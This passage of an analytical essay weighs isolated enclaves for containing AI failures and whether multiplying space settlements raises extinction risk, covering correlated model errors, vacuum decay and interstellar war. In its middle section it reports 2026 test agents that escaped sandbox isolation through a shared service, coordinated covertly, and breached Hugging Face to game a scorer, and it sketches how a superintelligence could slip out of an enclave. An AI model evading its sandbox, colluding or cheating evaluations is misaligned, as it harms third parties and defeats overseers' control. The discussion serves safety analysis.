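A slow connection would help somewhat. At 1,000 bytes a day, a two-trillion-byte AI would need about 5.5 million years to send itself out. But 1,000 bytes is enough for a paragraph containing bad advice or an offer to a guard. Drexler later argued that manufacturing at this scale does not need self-replicating machines. If so, people could get the benefits without building the most dangerous thing the laboratory was meant to hold. Similarly, developers might get much of what they want from AI systems too weak to need an enclave.

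The most ambitious plans to move computers away from people now involve satellites. SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites into orbits with almost constant sunlight (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space*, 2026). The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the plan in November. SpaceX says the satellites could meet the growing demand for computing while taking less electricity and water from Earth (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, adds that the plan avoids physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground, but SpaceX does not offer it as a way to confine a disaster.

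The satellites would also make poor enclaves. They would have their own power, but Converge Digest reports that lasers would connect most of them to one another, and SpaceX's Starlink network would connect them to Earth. They would orbit at most about 1,000 kilometres up, a distance a signal covers in three thousandths of a second. Having no crew would mean an AI had nobody on board to persuade, but it would also mean that nobody could unplug the hardware by hand. The satellites would not form a separate jurisdiction, because international law keeps a satellite under the control of the country that registers it.

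### Ten systems or ten copies?

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when backups fail together from a single cause. Ten enclaves running copies of one AI model with a hidden fault could fail this way, like the ten settlements whose air supply ran on the same software. This is the *c* in the formula for common shocks, and adding enclaves would not reduce it.

Suppose any given system has a 5 per cent chance of such a fault. In the table, faults in the ten different systems are independent.

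| | Ten different systems | Ten copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fails | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | One in ten trillion | 5% |

Using different AI systems in the enclaves makes it almost impossible to lose everything at once, but much more likely that at least one system fails. Variety therefore helps only if the enclaves contain failures. If a single failure had more than about a 10 per cent chance of escaping and destroying everything, ten different systems would be more dangerous than ten copies of the same one.

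Real AI systems are somewhere between those columns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated. In practice copies differ a little, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by having ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide.

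They convert this into a number of independent forecasters. If *N* systems have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies were worth about 1.4. Adding more hardly helped, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, however large *N* becomes. Models from four different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5.

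Training methods were part of the cause. Developers often finish a model by training it to give the kind of answer that people prefer. When Begin and colleagues compared one model before and after this step, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Two enclaves that trained their own models this way might end up more alike than their operators intended.

Buying models from different companies does not guarantee variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly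 described a connection. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. The most capable systems, which most need confining, may therefore have the least variety.

Jo (2026) warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such results depend on what one counts as independent and on which models and questions one compares. Two students can fall for the same trick question without copying. A wrong quiz answer is also very different from a hidden aim, and nobody has measured how often separately built systems would share one. But if dangerous faults were as correlated as different models' quiz errors, two systems that each had a 5 per cent chance of a fault would both have one about 2 per cent of the time, more than eight times the 0.25 per cent expected if they were independent.

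Selection could gradually remove the variety among the enclaves' systems. Suppose ten enclaves start with ten different systems, and whenever one fails, its operators replace it with a copy of a system that has survived. Eventually all ten run the same system. It may be the safest of the original ten, but any fault it still has is now in every enclave. Copying the survivors spreads prudence, but it also makes the enclaves more likely to fail together.

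### How isolation failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into software. Each agent had to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents all installed software through one internal service, and some found they could leave messages for one another there.

Two people from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents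 divided up the work and achieved things that none of them could have done alone.

OpenAI's staff had removed an earlier message board without realising what it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an overload took down the shared service on 4 July, and that rebuilding it happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way to communicate. In late May, one team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' systems.

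These were tests and training runs that people could stop, and the harm remained limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack wrong. Still, OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, about nine days after the attack began.

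Developers other than OpenAI have had this problem too. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

The July incident is weak evidence about enclaves that share nothing, because these agents shared a service, a developer and in many cases a model. It is much better evidence of how hard it is to know that nothing is shared. OpenAI's engineers had a good reason for the connection, since the agents needed software to do their work, but a single overlooked use of the connection was enough. The agents also didn't need to plan in advance, because copies of the same model, stuck on similar problems, looked for help in the same place.

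The safeguards that OpenAI had left out might have mattered more than stronger isolation. The company estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, giving a model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around it. Both figures come from OpenAI, whose report METR did not check. METR's investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. Even so, unlike distance, monitoring and training address one cause of the break-in, which is that the agents were looking for a way out.

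### Which failures could enclaves confine?

Enclaves are well suited to containing a failure when nothing is actively working to spread it. If a saboteur burns down one data centre, the others keep running. If one enclave loses its records, another can supply copies, provided it kept old versions and did not automatically copy the damage. A weak AI system that misreads a sensor might ruin a batch of medicine in the factory it controls, but it could not affect a factory that runs on a different system. In each case, people can study what went wrong and warn the other operators. Because the disaster destroys machines rather than a whole settlement, the people who made the mistake survive and can learn from it.

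Theft is harder to contain, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model anywhere, and shutting down the original enclave doesn't affect the copy. An enclave with no network still has employees, repair crews and deliveries of new chips, any of which could carry a copy out.

An enclave that did useful work would probably fail to confine a misaligned superintelligence, which could exploit any remaining connection, including the people who read its answers. Its makers could cut more connections, but each cut would make the system less useful and give an advantage to competitors with looser enclaves. Enclaves would not help if the flaw came from a training method that everyone used, because each operator would have reproduced the flaw independently.

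Between those extremes, an enclave could delay an escape. If a system needed a month to find a way out and its operators could detect the attempt within a day, they would have time to shut it down. But they would have to measure both times again for every new model. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July evaluations, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Years of safe operation with weaker models would therefore be poor evidence that the same enclave could hold a stronger one.

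## Does each new settlement add to the danger for all the others?

Every enclave or settlement is another place where a disaster could begin. If disasters stay local, this added risk is small compared with the benefit of having more survivors. But if some kind of disaster could spread everywhere and nothing could stop it, everyone's survival would depend on every settlement avoiding it.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone uses this to reverse the usual argument for settling space. A civilisation spread across the galaxy would contain so many independent groups that one would almost certainly start such a disaster eventually. Ord similarly argues that if people settled 100 billion star systems, the galaxy would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

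### How quickly does the danger add up?

Let *q* be the chance that a given settlement starts an unstoppable disaster in a given century. If *N* settlements act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If *q* is one in a billion, a civilisation with one settlement would wait 100 billion years on average for the disaster. With a billion settlements, the chance of the disaster would be 63 per cent per century. To keep the risk below 1 per cent per century for Ord's 100 billion systems, *q* would have to be below one in ten trillion.

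More settlements also make it less likely that separate local disasters will kill everyone, so the two effects need to be combined. As an illustration not taken from the literature, suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance (*p*) per century of dying in a local disaster and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody. With *N* settlements, the total risk is roughly *p^N* plus the result of the formula above.

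| Settlements | All die separately | One destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest with six settlements. Ten thousand are about as dangerous as two, and 100,000 are about as dangerous as one. The best number stays small even if the inputs change a lot. It rises only to nine if *q* is a thousand times lower, and to 19 if *q* stays the same but half of all settlements die each century. Each new settlement adds the same small danger but less protection than the one before.

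The formula has a weakness, however. It treats each settlement as a fresh chance of disaster, but whether the disaster is physically possible is the same for all of them. Let *m* be the probability that it is possible, and *a* the chance per century that a settlement starts it if so. The risk is then

*m*[1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*]

which can never exceed *m*, however many settlements there are or however long they last. If *m* is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that even a galaxy full of reckless settlements is safe from this disaster. Stone's near-certainty assumes that at least one such disaster is possible. He has since put the probability of that at anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the day.

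The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a single-planet version of the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "By default" here means in a world with limited policing and limited global cooperation, where people have many different motives. A civilisation spread between stars would fit that description better than Earth does, because a police ship might need decades to arrive. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls the extension to space the vulnerable universe hypothesis.

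The argument applies only to disasters that defenders cannot stop. A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the galaxy-wide disasters on Stone's list either allow some defence or depend on doubtful physics. Settlements might fight off replicators and beam weapons, and Stone now thinks that basic physics favours the defender. Vacuum decay is the clearest remaining case, because it would arrive almost as soon as the light that could warn of it, and no known material or weapon could stop it.

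### Is empty space stable?

In modern physics, even empty space contains fields. One of them, the Higgs field, gives many particles their mass. A field settles at a value where its energy is low, much as a ball settles in a valley. If a deeper valley exists elsewhere, the present state is metastable, meaning it survives small disturbances but could change if something pushed the field over the hill between the valleys.

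The change would start in a tiny bubble. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, compares it to a bubble of gas in a fizzy drink. Making the bubble's wall costs energy, while filling its inside with the lower-energy state releases energy. In the simplest version, a bubble of radius *R* has energy

*E* = 4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε

where σ is the cost per unit of wall area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. Doubling the radius multiplies the cost by four and the gain by eight. A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε therefore shrinks and disappears, while a larger one grows, and its wall soon approaches the speed of light.

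Nothing could resettle the places the bubble reached, because matter as we know it could not exist inside it. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* points out that even the worst ordinary disasters leave rocks, gas and dust that might one day form new planets.

Whether the Higgs field has a deeper valley depends very sensitively on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Its mass is about 172.4 GeV. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum would be completely stable if the mass were below about 171.5 GeV, only half a per cent less. The review finds that two leading values for the mass lie within about one standard deviation of this boundary, and another lies 2.6 standard deviations above it.

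Other comparisons give stronger evidence of metastability. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) cites a calculation in which the vacuum is stable only if one estimate of the mass is wrong by at least 1.9 standard deviations, or a more precise estimate by at least 5.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an error that large in the right direction is about 3 per cent for the first estimate and less than one in a million for the second. But the more precise estimate relies on simulations of particle collisions, and physicists disagree about exactly how it relates to the mass in the theory. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that the measurements cannot yet rule out stability.

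All these calculations also assume that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, stays correct up to energies nearly a million times higher than the largest collider reaches. An undiscovered particle could make the vacuum stable after all.

Metastability would not by itself put anyone in danger soon. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that decay may come 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but would still be extremely far off. The number of settlements does not affect this natural risk, and would matter only if people could trigger the decay.

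### Could anyone trigger it?

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that only about 500 joules would be enough to trigger vacuum decay, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram person by one metre. But that energy would have to form about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, in a region about three billion times smaller than a proton.

Smashing two particles together would almost never produce this arrangement, whatever their energy. The chance is reduced by a factor of around e^−1000, or about one in 10^434, so these collisions are no more dangerous than waiting for the vacuum to decay by itself. Cosmic rays support the view that colliders are safe, because they have collided at far higher energies than any machine can reach. Strumia estimates that the most energetic of these collisions may have been up to 10^60 times more common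 than researchers usually assume. Cosmic rays are much weaker evidence about a machine designed to bring a thousand particles together in exactly the right way, because nature has probably never done that.

Strumia speculates about two such machines. One would fire beams of electrons at a single point from all sides, each electron with millions of times the energy of a particle in today's largest collider. In his simulation, a slightly weaker stream had no lasting effect, while a stronger one started a bubble after about 20 million electrons. Their total energy was about 40 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric car batteries hold. But he chose favourable conditions and made approximations large enough to change the result. The other machine would create about 1,000 Higgs bosons that converged at once. Even at the energies he considers, each would travel less than a thousandth of a millimetre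 before decaying.

*Destroying the universe* judges that this precision is probably out of reach even for a galactic civilisation. Some physicists think microscopic black holes could also start a bubble, but making one by accelerating particles with existing methods would take a machine almost as long as the Milky Way's radius. The essay puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at about 90 per cent, and the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger its decay at about 25 per cent. More than half of the latter figure comes from unknown physics involving gravity, where the author calls the estimate a forced guess.

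Experts are divided on whether the vacuum is metastable. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report a survey sent to 105 researchers, of whom 20 replied. Seven put the probability of metastability at 70 per cent or more, seven put it at 10 per cent or less, and six put it at 50 per cent, often because they thought nobody could know. The average was 45.6 per cent.

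The survey then asked how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum was metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered zero, some arguing that the hot early universe, or some natural event since, would already have triggered it. Five gave 90 per cent or more, on the grounds that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. The paper reports an average of 18.8 per cent, which seems too low, because those five answers and two others it describes, of 50 and 10 per cent, would bring the average of the 20 answers to at least 25.5 per cent.

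Multiplying the averages for the two questions gives an *m* of roughly 9 to 12 per cent. This estimate is crude because averaging hides the split between people who think triggering is impossible and people who think it is almost certainly possible. The sample is also small, and some physicists refused to take part because they feared the press would use the results to suggest that present colliders are dangerous. The same fear may have lowered some of the answers.

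Stone nevertheless used 50 per cent as his own estimate. Finnveden objected that this figure was close to the survey's answer on whether decay is possible in principle, and that the experts had thought a deliberate trigger much less likely. Stone replied that one respondent had persuaded him that technology could eventually do anything physics permits. Finnveden answered that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could ever build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. His example shows that the laws of physics can permit a state that is impossible to reach from here.

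The resources needed to trigger a catastrophe matter as much as the probability. If a trigger required a galaxy's worth of machinery, a settlement around one star could not build it, and only a few very large powers would count towards *N*. If a machine within one solar system were enough, nearly every settlement would eventually count.

### Would scattered settlements go to war?

Others think dispersal would be dangerous even without exotic physics. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would make catastrophe more likely. In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone recalls him saying that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and Earth could no longer control it.

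The philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settlers would diverge until they had little in common, and that no government could keep order across the distances between them. Torres concluded that each civilisation would have to fear the others' weapons and so would have a reason to strike first. Marko Kovic's *Risks of Space Colonization* (2021) adds the dangers of misplaced priorities and of settlements that become morally terrible.

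The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019 that this picture of endless conflict was largely flawed. He worried that people would take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Rendall gives a more specific reason for optimism, which is that distance might leave settlements with less to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight, presumably because they hardly interact, and some scholars think barriers such as the Amazon have kept peace in South America partly by giving countries less to fight about.

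But Bolivia and Bhutan also have no means of destroying each other. If each had missiles that could destroy the other without warning, a lack of trade might not reassure them much. Torres's argument is therefore strongest for a few settlements around one star, where attackers may have the advantage. Rendall's is strongest for settlements around different stars, because a war between them would be slow and hard to win.

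If every pair of settlements could fight, the number of possible wars would grow much faster than the number of settlements. Ten settlements form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. If each settlement could reach only six neighbours, a thousand settlements would have at most 3,000 possible wars.

Most of those wars would also be local catastrophes. A war that destroys two settlements out of a thousand raises *p*, the risk each settlement faces separately, and a higher *p* is a reason to have more settlements. War is a reason to have fewer settlements only if it tends to draw in everyone, or if each new settlement makes all the existing ones much more likely to fight.

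In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) considers fragmentation a greater danger than the natural ones that settlement would guard against. He imagines settlers leaving for another star and their better-armed descendants returning a few million years later to take the Earth. Spreading out protects against a single astronomical event, but he argues that such events are predictable, unlike the development of civilisations. He concludes that a civilisation that has to leave should move all together.

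This compares how predictable the dangers are, but not how likely they are. An unpredictable war might be extremely rare, and a predicted exploding star is harmless only to people who can protect themselves, which Harry assumes they can. For example, his future engineers avoid a passing star by firing about five Earth masses of hydrogen past the Sun to move it. His alternative to settlement also has a serious common shock. A giant shade would protect the Earth from the ageing Sun, and if it failed, everything living on the planet could die within hours unless a backup was already in position.

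### Can people prevent the disaster and stay independent?

Stone has since looked for ways to settle space without making an unstoppable disaster nearly inevitable. He thinks the danger comes from having actors that are numerous, powerful and different from one another. Removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. But selection for prudence needs many settlements that make different choices and live with the results, so every remedy removes some of what selection depends on.

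One proposal is to send AI monitors with every group of settlers. Finnveden thinks that people who understood the danger could use these monitors to stop anyone from causing a disaster. Jacob Watts, whom Stone quotes, suggests a limited version that would look for signs of a dangerous experiment, alert others if it found any, and immediately delete everything else it saw. It would have little power of its own.

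Each monitor would have to be in the settlement it watches. A settlement ten light years away would see a suspicious machine ten years late, and its ships, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would take another century to arrive. But if every settlement used the same monitor, a shared flaw could make them all fail at once. Suppose monitors cut each settlement's chance of starting an unstoppable disaster from one in a million per century to one in a billion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance per century that a shared flaw makes them destroy everybody. With 1,000 settlements, the monitors would cut the combined risk about tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent per century. With ten settlements, they would raise it about tenfold. They would be worth having only if there were more than about 100 settlements.

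Another remedy is to limit the resources that any settlement may own. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could stop settlements that exceeded the limit, or the settlements could agree to act together against them. Stone objects that an enforcer might become corrupt or start the disaster itself, and that it would threaten everyone's freedom. Stone also argues that an agreement among billions of settlements would probably fail somewhere, because a few of them could combine their resources.

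The limit would also have to be lower than the amount of material a trigger requires, which nobody knows. It could work against a machine the size of a galaxy, but one of the accelerators in *Destroying the universe* would be only about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and a settlement that owned a single star might have enough material for it. Inspectors would probably find a structure that size easily, so inspection is more promising than a limit on ownership.

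Shared values might make enforcement unnecessary. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, few would risk destroying everyone. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. People could also send the same AI system to every star, with updates from a central authority. But settlements that all acted alike would no longer be independent, and Stone notes that their combined chance of starting a disaster would be close to either zero or one.

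The remaining option is to have fewer independent actors. People could send machines to collect energy and materials without founding new communities, or live in virtual worlds where they could not affect anything outside. This would lower *N* directly but give up most of the protection against local disasters.

None of these remedies would stop an alien civilisation from triggering vacuum decay if it were able to, and a human civilisation that stayed small might have less influence over what aliens did.

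Settlements would lose the least independence if the rules covered only experiments that could destroy everyone. Selection could not make settlements more careful about those experiments anyway. Settlements could still choose their own policies on virus research and other dangers that might stay local, and selection could continue to act on those choices. It would be hard to stop a monitor, once installed in every settlement, from enforcing other rules as well.

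Stone would like interstellar travel to wait until people have solved these problems, because a group that had already left might refuse a monitor. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* agreed that rules should ideally come before fast self-replicating probes. But the commenter was much less sure that waiting would help once people could build such probes, because they might carry some settlers out of reach of any disaster.

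### Could some settlements get out of reach?

The expansion of the universe will eventually put some regions out of reach of one another. The same commenter says that in 100 to 150 billion years, about ten times the present age of the universe, it will cut off the Local Group, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, from everything else. The commenter gives no source, but the figure fits Ord's in *The Precipice*. Even after the Local Group is cut off, a vacuum decay that started inside it could destroy every settlement among its hundreds of billions of stars.

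Fleeing at high speed would separate some settlements sooner, though not at once. If two probes leave in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light, the speed of each measured from the other is about 94 per cent of light speed, not 140 per cent, so a signal or a bubble can still pass between them. Another commenter reports a chatbot's estimate that cosmic expansion would cut them off after about 20 billion years.

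A head start helps only if the settlers travel extremely fast. If they had a lead of a million light years and travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a bubble expanding at the speed of light would catch them after 100 million years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 99.99 per cent, it would take ten billion years, long enough for the expansion of the universe to start carrying some of them out of reach. They could not make many stops to build new ships without losing their lead.

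*Destroying the universe* includes a simple model of this race. In the extreme case, settlers spread at the speed of light and, in each galaxy, either trigger a decay as soon as they arrive or never do. The geometry implies that about 11 per cent of the settled galaxies would survive if there were 100 triggers in the whole region the settlers could ever reach, and about 1 per cent if there were 1,000. Nearly all the survivors would be at the outer edge, because a bubble that started behind them could never catch up. If the settlers were slow enough for the bubbles to overtake them, almost nothing would survive.

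Any region that permanently escaped danger from the others could also never be resettled, as Ord notes. If such a region were reckless and destroyed itself, prudent regions would make up a larger share of those left, but prudent settlers could never take its place.
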